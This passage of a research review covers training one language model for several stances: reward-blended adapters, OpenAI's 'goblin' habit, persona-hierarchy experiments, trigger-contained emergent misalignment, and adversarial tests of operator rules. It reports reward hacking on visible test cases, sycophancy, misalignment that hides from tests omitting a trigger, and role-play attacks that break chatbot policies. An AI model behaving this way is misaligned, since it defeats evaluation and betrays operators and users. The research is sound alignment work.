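Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by training the blends directly. At each step, their method draws random weights w for the rewards, generates a response with parameters blended according to w, and scores it with the same w. The objective is the expected value of

Σ_i w_i · r_i(x,y) − β · KL( π(·|x,w) ‖ π0(·|x) )

averaged over the random weights. This notation is slightly simplified, since the method can also vary the strength of the penalty.

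The largest version stores a full copy of the model for each reward. A smaller one copies only the attention layers, which takes about 20% as much extra memory, and it performed nearly as well. In summarisation tests, mostly on models with 220 million parameters, both versions beat rewarded soups when the weight was split between rewards. With three rewards, rewarded soups did better when one reward had all the weight, because the method then used a model trained only for that reward.

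Wang and colleagues also tried putting the reward weights in the prompt. The prompted models wrote good summaries, but changing the reward weights had little effect on their output. A 60-million-parameter model behaved almost identically at every setting, while a 770-million-parameter model responded much better. The prompted models needed about 60,000 training steps to become steerable, compared with 10,000 for the blended ones. These models are old and small by current standards, so it is unclear whether prompting would catch up at a larger scale.

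### Separate adapters

Copying whole layers of a large model takes a lot of memory, but LoRA adapters need much less. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it adds 16 × (4,096 + 4,096), or about 131,000, which is 0.8% as many.

The simplest arrangement is one adapter for each application. The company's software loads the tutor's adapter for the school and the reviewer's for the software firm. Training the tutor can't make the reviewer gentler, because the original weights stay frozen and the adapters share no parameters. But this separation also prevents useful transfer, such as better bug-finding, and each application needs its own training run. The company also has several small sets of weights on top of a shared base, so this isn't strictly one set of weights.

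Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, train the adapters together instead. Their method, LambdaMix, has one adapter per reward. With two rewards, the weights of a layer are

W(λ) = W₀ + s · (λ₁ B₁A₁ + λ₂ B₂A₂)

where W₀ is the frozen original, each product BA is an adapter, s is a constant, and λ₁ + λ₂ = 1. A GRPO group comes from a single blend, and the same λ then weights the rewards. Both adapters can learn from both rewards whenever their weights are above zero.

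The researchers trained models to be helpful and harmless, and compared LambdaMix with a version that puts λ in the prompt. The table shows reward-model scores for Qwen3.5-9B, where higher is better. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest average score across eleven settings of λ.

| Measure | λ in the prompt | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness at equal weights | 5.380 | 5.586 |
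| Harmlessness at equal weights | 8.164 | 8.487 |
| Range of helpfulness | 0.300 | 1.931 |
| Range of harmlessness | 0.379 | 1.982 |

A wide range is useful only if the settings offer real alternatives, meaning that no other setting is better on one score without being worse on the other. Ten of LambdaMix's eleven settings met this test, but only five did when λ was in the prompt. Prompting therefore still lagged well behind blending in a model about forty times the size of Wang and colleagues' main one.

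Blending the adapters with fixed reward weights gave worse results, as did varying the reward weights with a fixed blend. This matches the calculation for the reviewer and tutor, where both the policy and the reward had to depend on the label.

LambdaMix needed one training run and two adapters, while each of the two sets of specialists it was compared with needed five of each. At equal weights, LambdaMix beat all ten specialists on both scores. This is surprising because a fully trained specialist should be hard to beat at its own balance of rewards, so the specialists may not have reached their best performance. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes requests between adapters achieved a better set of trade-offs between rewards than LambdaMix. The training and test scores also seem to come from the same family of reward models, so some of the improvement may reflect quirks of those models.

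These experiments test whether a model's behaviour can be adjusted by degree, but many applications need the model to follow a role. A school, for example, wants a tutor who withholds finished code but freely explains an error message. A system prompt can state that rule in a sentence, while a number expresses it poorly. Prompting's weak results with numerical weights are therefore weak evidence of how well it works for roles, and the collapse under role numbers in *Forty Shades of Blue* suggests that a short prompt can have a very large effect.

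Numerical control makes more sense for qualities that vary by degree. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the same methods to let a model vary its sensitivity to risk.

### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Switching between reasoning at length and answering at once is a simpler case of two behaviours in one model. Alibaba's original Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, let users switch between these modes within the same weights. According to the models' technical report, the developers first used RL to strengthen reasoning, then SFT on a mixture of responses with and without reasoning, and then RL on a broader range of tasks.

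In *Forty Shades of Blue*, enabling thinking raised the original Qwen3-8B's average on the general-ability tests from 62.9% to 75.8%. But combining the modes may have reduced performance somewhat. According to the technical report, scores in thinking mode fell slightly on hard maths and coding tests during the last two stages, which the developers accepted to make the model more versatile.

In July 2025, the Qwen team stopped combining thinking and non-thinking modes in one model and released them separately, saying this would give the best quality. The following month, DeepSeek put both modes into a single model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

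Alibaba's split is weak evidence that the modes interfere, because the separate models also had newer training, which could explain their better scores. A controlled test would train a combined model and two separate ones from the same starting point, with the same data and amount of training for each mode. Even if the combined model scored slightly lower, a company might prefer to store and maintain only one model.

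### Stances imposed from outside

A company can also give two products different behaviour without changing the policy, by adding a classifier, a separate program that checks requests or responses and blocks some of them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers aimed at a narrow range of questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If a company runs the same weights with a strict classifier for the public and a looser one for approved researchers, the two groups see different stances from one policy.

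This kind of stance can't spread to other behaviour through shared parameters, and the company can change it without retraining the model. But it disappears if someone runs the weights without the classifier. A tester who sees only the finished product can't tell whether a refusal came from the weights or the classifier, so a test of the weights has to run with the outside safeguards switched off.

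Other methods act on each token as the model generates it. Wang and colleagues tested one that mixes the outputs of a fine-tuned model and its starting model, so a user can choose how strongly the fine-tuning applies. Running both models for every token nearly doubled generation time.

A classifier is better at blocking a response than at producing a good one. Suppose the school's tutor uses the unlabelled policy from the earlier example, which is blunt 82% of the time. A classifier catches 90% of blunt replies, wrongly rejects 5% of gentle ones, and requests a new reply after each rejection. The model has to write about four replies for each one the pupil sees, and 32% of the replies the pupil sees are still blunt. If the school used the reviewer's policy, which is blunt 99.7% of the time, even a perfect classifier would reject about 360 replies for each gentle one it let through.

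## Why do behaviours trained under one prompt appear under others?

A company can train one model under several system prompts and reward different behaviour under each. OpenAI did something like this for the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, and a habit it rewarded in one personality also became more common outside that personality. Experiments on small open models suggest that this spread depends on the prompt, the behaviour and the model's earlier training.

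### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its metaphors asked colleagues to include those words. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

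The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and most of it came from a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

A playful prompt might lead a model to mention goblins without any training, so OpenAI also examined its rewards. Among responses the model had sampled during RL, it compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it.

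OpenAI describes a loop that could then have made the habit stronger:

1. RL rewards playful responses under the Nerdy prompt, and some of them mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the responses it samples.
3. Developers reuse some of those responses as SFT data.
4. The model trained on that data produces goblins even more readily.

A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

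OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

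### What OpenAI's account can't establish

OpenAI did not report a control run without the Nerdy reward, so other rewards or data may have caused part of the rise. It also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. The audit found a reward that would strengthen the habit. Creature responses scored higher in 76.2% of datasets, compared with about 50% for a reward with no preference, but how much higher they scored is unknown. Responses that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness rather than the word itself.

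The account also does not distinguish direct spread through shared parameters from spread through reused responses. During training, the behaviour became more common even without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests direct spread, at least if OpenAI measured this within a single RL run. The further increase in GPT-5.5 fits the reuse of old responses better.

Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy prompt. Two-thirds of them had come from that prompt, so the total would have fallen even if the model's weights had not changed. OpenAI gives no results for a model trained entirely after it changed the rewards and data.

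The figures from ordinary use are also much less even than "nearly the same relative proportion" suggests. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional. The two releases differ in much more than one reward, so these figures don't refute the measurements made during training. Still, the habit grew most under Nerdy and the personalities that sound most like it.

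OpenAI could trace the problem because the habit was the use of a single noun, which is easy to search for. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the case, argues that changes that are harder to search for, such as a shift in how often a model calls its tools, could spread in the same way without anyone noticing.

### How much of the change is shared?

Suppose a model shows some habit in 1% of its responses under each of two system prompts. Training then gives a reward of 1 to responses with the habit and 0 to all others, but only under the first prompt, with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.5. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of the habit under that prompt, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.39. The odds rise from 0.0101 to 0.0746, so the habit appears in 6.9% of responses under the first prompt.

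The ideal policy would leave the second prompt at 1%, but a network with shared parameters may not. The logit of p is log(p/(1 − p)), and the reward raised it by r/β = 2 under the first prompt. If a share s of that change also reaches the second prompt, then

logit(p₂ after) = logit(p₂ before) + s · r/β

| Share of the logit change | Rewarded prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 6.9% | 1.0% |
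| Half (s = 0.5) | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| All (s = 1) | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The same arithmetic shows how OpenAI's goblins could be concentrated in one personality while increasing by a similar factor under others. Suppose the habit had started 78 times rarer under the second prompt, at about 0.013% of responses. With s = 1, it would rise to about 0.095%, roughly a sevenfold increase under both prompts. Narrowness, the difference between the two rates, would be 6.8 points, which would make the habit look confined to the first prompt. But users of the second prompt would see it in about one response in 1,100, up from one in 7,800.

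When a habit is rare, the logarithm of its relative increase is close to its change in logit, so PC Gamer's figures can be put on the same scale. The changes under the Quirky, Friendly and default personalities were about 0.58, 0.35 and 0.13 times the change under Nerdy. These ratios would be estimates of s only if the Nerdy reward had caused the whole difference between the two releases, which is unlikely. They still suggest that s varies with the prompt, so one number can't describe how far a habit spreads.

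### Distance from the default persona

Zhao and colleagues propose that how far a trained behaviour spreads to other prompts depends on how close the training prompt is to the model's default persona. In their persona hierarchy model, the default persona influences behaviour in every context, and a system prompt adds a local persona to it. Training under a prompt that hardly changes the default persona alters what all contexts share, so the behaviour spreads. It spreads less when the prompt evokes a very different character, because training then mostly alters the local persona.

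Zhao and colleagues used SFT to make Qwen3-4B accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, which raised acceptance from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling the trained model to refuse such requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%, whereas the original model had accepted none under that prompt. When a prompt told the original model to accept everything, it accepted 76.1% of harmful requests. If other habits behave similarly, an instruction like the one in Codex will reduce a default habit without reliably removing it.

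The main experiment was the grid of 120 training runs described in the section on measurement, all of them SFT. The system prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", an angel, a homunculus, a string of random characters and the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The behaviours were:

- **Goblins.** The training responses answered ordinary requests and always mentioned a goblin.
- **Short reasoning.** The model learned from brief, correct solutions to maths problems.
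- **Sycophancy.** In training, the user gave a correct answer to a sum and the assistant praised it. In the test, the user's answer was wrong.
- **Reward hacking.** The model learned to satisfy the stated test of a task without solving it, for example with code that handled only the visible test cases.

Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues ran each model on 10,000 web texts under every system prompt. They averaged the internal activity at the last input token to get a vector μ(c) for each prompt c, and measured its distance from the vector with no system prompt:

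d(c) = 1 − cos( μ(c), μ(default) )

They averaged this distance over a band of middle layers and, after fine-tuning, compared it with the narrowness of each behaviour. Greater distance went with greater narrowness, with an average correlation over the four behaviours of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A correlation of 0.72 would account for about half the variation in narrowness, and one of 0.59 for about a third. Rank correlations, which give less weight to extreme values, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. Zhao and colleagues therefore use distance to judge which prompts will confine a behaviour better than others, not to predict how far it will spread. It's also debatable whether the distance measures a persona. A string of random characters has no obvious persona, but it may still change the model's internal state enough for training to tie a behaviour to it.

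*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers separate evidence that similarity to the assistant matters. When models learned from stories with contrasting characters, the assistant took on the behaviour of the more assistant-like one. The effect also appeared in personas set by a system prompt.

### Where the behaviour depends on the prompt

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the parts of the input that a learned behaviour depended on. They replaced a fine-tuned model's internal activity at certain tokens, one layer at a time, with the untrained model's activity on the same input. If this activation patching makes the behaviour rarer, the replaced activity was helping to produce it.

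The researchers patched either the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn together, or only the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is the same in every context. Goblin habits that stayed confined to one prompt depended mainly on the system prompt. The goblin habit trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which spread widely, depended mainly on the assistant's marker. For reward hacking trained under that same prompt, patching the assistant's marker at layer 16 cut the rate of hacking from 72% to 46%.

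This fits the persona hierarchy model, but part of the pattern would hold under any theory, because a behaviour that appears under only one system prompt has to depend on that prompt somewhere in the network. Patching shows where that dependence is, but not that activity at the shared marker represents a persona.

### Earlier training can make later training spread

The correlation alone can't show that distance causes narrowness, so Zhao and colleagues changed the models before training the behaviour. In one experiment, which also used SFT, they first trained the model on a behaviour with no system prompt, then on the same behaviour under a specific prompt. The table gives rates averaged over three such prompts.

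| Training | Goblins, trained prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Hacking, trained prompt | Hacking, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% | 78.0% | 27.0% |
| Both, in that order | 72.8% | 68.0% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

The gap between the goblin rate under the trained prompt and the rate under other prompts fell from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8, mostly because the first stage had already taught the habit under all prompts. The effect of the second stage is more informative. Training under a specific prompt left the goblin rate under other prompts at 0.4% when done alone, but raised it from 46.4% to 68.0% when done after the first stage. In logits, this increase was about two-thirds as large as the one under the trained prompt.

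Earlier training on a different behaviour could have a similar effect. Learning the goblin habit before learning to be sycophantic cut the narrowness of the model's sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The first stage of training had also moved the specific prompts closer to the default persona.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed how the model responds under a prompt they call Playful Mentor, which is the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt. They trained the model under Playful Mentor to respond to web texts as it would with no system prompt, and then trained each behaviour under that prompt as before. For comparison, they also matched Playful Mentor to other characters, or matched two unrelated prompts to each other. The last three columns show narrowness in points.

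| First stage | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Matched to the default persona | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Matched to a competitive character | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Two unrelated prompts matched | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

For sycophancy and reward hacking, this is the best evidence that moving a prompt towards the default persona makes later training spread. Some of the fall in sycophancy's narrowness may come from extra training of any kind, since matching two unrelated prompts lowered it by 9 points. The goblin habit fits the theory worst, because it remained almost as narrow as before even though the distance fell by 94%. This may be partly because the goblin responses came from a model using the Playful Mentor sentence, so their whole style suited that prompt.

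The goblin habit stayed with the Nerdy sentence in these experiments but spread at OpenAI. Part of this conflict may come from measurement, since a rise to 0.4% elsewhere could be a large relative increase in a habit that hardly existed before. OpenAI also trained its models over several generations and reused their responses, which could have made the habit part of the default persona. The two-stage results suggest that further rewards under the Nerdy prompt would then increase it everywhere. RL could also matter, but Zhao and colleagues used only SFT to train the goblin habit. An RL run on an open model that rewards goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt, without reusing responses, would show how much the habit spreads directly.

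### Holding the default persona still

If behaviours spread by changing the default persona, developers could try to confine them by keeping it fixed. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularisation. Training proceeds under the chosen system prompt, but the loss also includes a penalty for changing the responses the model gives without one. For SFT, the loss is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + E[ KL( π0(·|default, x) ‖ π_θ(·|default, x) ) ]

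where L_task is the ordinary imitation loss and E averages over requests x. The usual KL penalty in RL compares the two policies under the training prompt, where the developer wants a change. This one applies where the developer wants none.

The researchers tested it with "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, under which behaviours normally spread widely.

| Model and behaviour | Trained prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Trained prompt, penalty | Other prompts, penalty |
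|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but it also reduced the spread of hacking to other prompts. The Llama model still hacked in about a quarter of cases under those prompts. A simpler version worked about as well. Instead of using an explicit penalty, it mixes the starting model's own responses, sampled with no system prompt, into the training data.

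In RL, the same idea largely prevented the behaviour from developing, rather than confining it as it had in SFT. When Zhao and colleagues used the penalty in the GRPO runs with the flawed checker, described earlier, it cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under all four test prompts, including the training prompt.

They suggest this is because SFT shows the model the behaviour in every example, whereas RL can reinforce an exploit only after the model has sampled it. A penalty on unusual responses makes the exploit rarer everywhere, so the reward seldom strengthens it. In the calculation above, the penalty reduces the share s in SFT and prevents most of the logit change in RL.

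The new penalty seems to have preserved useful learning. Averaged over the four prompts, accuracy was 39.5% before training, 44.0% after ordinary GRPO and 44.2% with the new penalty. A standard KL penalty of the same weight also stopped the hacking, but accuracy was only 40.3%. With 150 test problems, a single accuracy score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the accuracy gains are much less certain than the fall in hacking. Raising the weight of the new penalty mainly lowered accuracy.

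These RL results don't show that the penalty can confine a wanted stance to the prompt it was trained under. Reward hacking was unwanted everywhere, so removing it under the training prompt was also desirable. A company that wanted a playful Nerdy personality would need the playfulness to remain under the training prompt, and nobody has tested the penalty on RL that trains a behaviour meant to be kept.

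### Triggers that kept behaviour in

Some behaviours stay limited to prompts that contain a cue, even without any such penalty. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, used SFT to train three open models on harmful advice, the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment. Every training request ended with an instruction to answer between a start tag and an end tag, and every harmful reply did so. The data contained no good advice to teach the models when to behave well.

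Saxena then asked unrelated open questions with and without the instruction. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers with the instruction, then without it.

| Model | Medical advice | Extreme sports advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 22.8 / 0.0 | 25.0 / 2.5 | 40.0 / 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 / 0.2 | 8.8 / 1.3 | 21.3 / 13.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2 / 1.0 | 26.3 / 2.5 | 32.5 / 6.3 |

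Medical training without any trigger had produced misaligned answers 9.5% to 23.5% of the time, so the trigger hid the misalignment from a test that left it out, rather than making the models safer. Reworded triggers also produced misaligned answers. In one Qwen model, the rate was 21.8% with the original instruction and 11.2% and 10.0% with two rephrased versions. Another Qwen model learned its harmful advice with an instruction to open each reply by saying that it looks like a duck. It gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% when the phrase was about a duck quacking instead.

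Saxena concludes that a trigger is enough to contain the behaviour and that examples of good behaviour play no role. The medical results support this, but the financial ones don't, because adding 20% good advice cut misalignment on prompts without the trigger from 16.3% to 2.5% in Qwen and from 6.3% to zero in Gemma.

### Does distance explain the difference?

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with triggers that had much less content. They used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice, putting one of four triggers in the system prompt. They then tested the model on general questions outside finance.

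| Trigger | With trigger | Without trigger | Without trigger, after training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-digit session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 3.3% |
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 4.6% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| The homunculus character | 67.0% | 27.7% | 2.4% |

The order is roughly what the persona hierarchy model would predict. A session number doesn't suggest a new character, and the behaviour trained with it spread almost everywhere. The homunculus trigger confined the behaviour best. However, the researchers don't report how far these triggers were from the default persona.

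Distance doesn't explain the contrast with Saxena's near-zero medical results well. Like the session number, a formatting instruction doesn't suggest a new character, so if distance were the explanation, it should leak too. Saxena also used the same tags for all three subjects, so a property of the trigger can't explain why financial advice leaked when medical advice didn't.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from comparing medicine with finance. Both studies trained Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice, and there their results are closer. Saxena's model gave misaligned answers 65% as often without the trigger as with it. For the four triggers in the table, the equivalent figures range from 41% to 85%.

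Saxena suggests that harmful financial advice is harder to isolate because ideas such as risk and return appear throughout general knowledge. The test questions may also raise the rate without the trigger. Saxena reused the eight open questions from the insecure-code experiment, and the one about making a quick buck is close to finance and could alone add up to 12.5 points. The financial and sports rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each is based on 80 answers. If so, differences of a few points mean little.

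The tags may also have helped to contain the harmful medical advice. In training, the model always wrote an opening tag before giving harmful advice, which made the tag a strong cue. Without the instruction, the model would usually leave the tag out. A system prompt provides no such cue inside the reply. Researchers could test this by starting the reply with the tag but omitting the instruction. If the harmful advice returned, the containment would depend more on the tag than on the instruction.

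The studies also differ in training strength. Zhao and colleagues used about five times as many financial examples, and their models were misaligned far more often even with the trigger present. A behaviour may also spread while remaining tied to a cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes one component of emergent misalignment that appears everywhere and another that appears only when something in the prompt resembles the training data. An experiment could measure how far each study's triggers are from the default persona, then train the same model on the same advice with each trigger. This would show how much of the remaining difference that distance explains.

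## How faithfully do models keep to the stance they are given?

Suppose a school's system prompt tells a model to give pupils hints but never finished code, and the model gives a pupil finished code anyway. The model may be unable to act as a tutor. It may be able to, but revert under pressure to its default persona, which helps with whatever the user asks. Or it may be able to follow either the school or the pupil, and have given the pupil's request priority. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, even though the reply looks the same.

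### Rules for 300 invented deployments

In *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether general-purpose models follow an organisation's own rules when the system prompt states them. They picked 30 industries from a US government list and had GPT-4.1 write the policies in stages. For each industry, it named the main risks, described ten uses of a chatbot, and then listed what the chatbot may and may not do in each. The limits are much tighter for a legal assistant that explains court procedure to the public than for a research assistant for lawyers. In another example, an online learning platform's assistant must not review, edit or improve students' essays, which most models readily do.

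The researchers kept 1,100 prohibitions that a reader could check from the conversation alone, and tested models in three ways.

- **Single request.** The user asks directly for something the policy forbids.
- **Ordinary conversation.** The user makes two to four permitted requests, then a forbidden one on a related topic.
- **Adversarial conversation.** One model plans five strategies for getting the chatbot to break a rule. Another plays the user for up to seven turns and adapts to the replies.

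GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 5. For example, if the policy forbids drafting contracts, a refusal that points to approved templates scores 1, a list of key clauses with advice on writing them scores 4, and a complete contract scores 5. The table shows failures as percentages, and only a 5 counts as a failure. In the adversarial test, a rule counts as broken if any of the five strategies succeeds.

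| Model | Single request, no policy | Single request | Ordinary conversation | Adversarial conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 84.4 |

Stating the policy clearly works for single requests, although the low failure rates depend partly on the strict threshold for failure. If a score of 4 also counts as a failure, the single-request rates rise to between 1.2% and 12.4%. A tutor that explains every line of the solution without typing it out would count as a failure only under this broader definition.

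In Varshney and colleagues' ordinary multi-turn conversations, only Llama 3.1 8B did clearly worse than on single requests, so these conversations don't support their conclusion that compliance weakens over several turns. The weakening came with an adversary, which had large advantages because it knew the policy and the rule it was meant to break, and had five attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 6% per attempt would produce the overall 25% for GPT-4o, and about 31% would produce the 84% for Qwen3 8B. Role-play was among the most effective strategies against GPT-4o.

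The judge may also have counted too many failures. Two people labelled 26 of GPT-4o's replies to attacks. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.73 with each other (1 is perfect) but only 0.51 with the judge. They dismissed some violations the judge had flagged because the replies contained only generic or fictional information. However, Varshney and colleagues didn't test whether models refuse requests the policy allows, so a tutor that refused every request would get a perfect score. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist such attacks better.

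### Losing the ability to take the other side

Training towards one stance can make a model worse at taking the opposite one on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) studied this with questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. For example, a traveller can settle the whole trip beforehand or decide along the way. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a model towards each value in six opposing pairs, rather than comparing the stages of a released model, and saved checkpoints during training. They then took three measurements on questions the model hadn't seen.

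- **Default.** How often does the model prefer the trained side when the prompt names no side? Dierking and colleagues call a strong shift towards that side default collapse.
- **Steerability.** How often does the model follow instructions in both directions? It must prefer the planned trip when told to value structure, and the flexible one when told to value openness.
- **Recognition.** How often can the model tell which answer expresses which value, again for both sides?

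The table gives the results for a Llama 3.1 model after SFT on one side, and then after further SFT on recognition questions only.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions in both directions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The 50% comes from averaging copies trained in opposite directions. A model guessing at random would pass the steerability test on about 25% of questions. The model passed on only 0.9%, so it chose the trained answer almost every time, whatever the instruction. Its recognition score was also below chance. It had probably learned to pick the trained option in any multiple-choice question, including questions about what an option meant.

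The model lost much less of its ability to argue for the untrained side when it wrote its own answers. A judge scored these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 is full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. The average score under instructions to take the untrained side fell from about 6.3 to 5.1, so the model still argued for that side more often than not. This result and the quick recovery after recognition training suggest that one-sided training had blocked the ability more than erased it. Dierking and colleagues add that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two similar tasks.

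They see the loss of recognition as closely linked to the loss of steerability, but on their second dataset, which consists of political survey questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

### Is RL, SFT or preference tuning responsible?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) all reduced steerability in these experiments. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The results don't show which method reduced steerability most, because Dierking and colleagues used SFT on three models, RLHF only on Llama 3.1 and DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini, with a single training run for each configuration.

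The strength of training mattered within each method. With DPO, the default collapsed almost completely to one side at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% with a KL weight of β = 2 and fell below 25% with β = 0.05. A model can therefore have a very strong default and still take the other side when asked.

The RLHF results are harder to interpret. Weakening the KL penalty from β = 0.2 to β = 0.001 raised the trained side's share of default answers from 52% to 92%, and steerability on multiple-choice questions fell faster. In written answers the order was roughly reversed, and the runs with stronger penalties ended up less steerable. This may be because the researchers calculated the reward and the penalty exactly over the two supplied answers instead of sampling responses, so the penalty did not constrain the rest of the model's output. With β = 0.1, the trained model gave the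 two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%.

One-sided data is the more likely cause, because no training example asked for the other side, so training never penalised the model for ignoring such instructions. A modest minority of dissenting raters didn't prevent the collapse. In the RLHF runs with the weakest penalty, the model preferred the trained side 93% of the time when 25% of the preference labels favoured the other side, about the same as with unanimous labels. When 45% of the labels favoured the other side, the model still preferred the trained side 70% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues' hidden-context theory predicts this exaggeration of majority preferences.

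For prompts where no context says which side to take, Dierking and colleagues propose a second penalty, with weight c, for straying from a chosen mix of perspectives. If ordinary RL would give a perspective the share p and the target share is q, the ideal share is proportional to

p^(1−a) · q^a, where a = c/(β + c)

Suppose RL would put 99% of answers on one side and the target is an even split. That side still gets about 91% with c = β, and about 61% with c = 9β. In two preliminary runs, the method moved the mix of answers towards its target, but the researchers have not shown that it preserves steerability.

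### Order, message role and stated priority

A model that can take either stance may still receive instructions for both. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) wrote 1,080 short tasks for software agents with conflicting instructions, so that no reply could follow them all. One task gives five different rules for capitalising the same field names, one each from the operator (the organisation deploying the model), a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. They moved the instructions between positions and message types without changing their wording. They used code to score the replies of 14 open models, most of which they tested with reasoning both off and on.

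The table gives the share of replies that followed one of the competing instructions, as a range across the models in each family. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank system instructions above the user's.

| Result | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier line wins, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| Earlier line wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
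| Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Model follows a declared priority | 51–77% | 51–99% | 92–94% |

When two instructions in the same message conflict, models usually follow the earlier one. They do so less often when the instructions are in separate messages, and Qwen 3 more often follows the later one. A model can therefore follow the earlier instruction when a system prompt contradicts itself, but the later one when a user contradicts the system prompt.

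The system role gave the operator's line surprisingly little protection. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed that line over a conflicting one less often when it was in the system message than when the same text, with the same label, came first in a user message. The drop was between 6 and 49 percentage points. But the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so this nearby text may have caused the drop. There was no drop in formatting tasks, which had no such tools.

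In the priority test, each instruction had a number, and the model had to obey the one with the lowest number. Reasoning helped the larger Qwen models a good deal. Qwen3.5-122B followed the rule 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. These figures exclude replies that followed neither instruction. When those replies are included, no model reliably kept even two priority levels in order 95% of the time.

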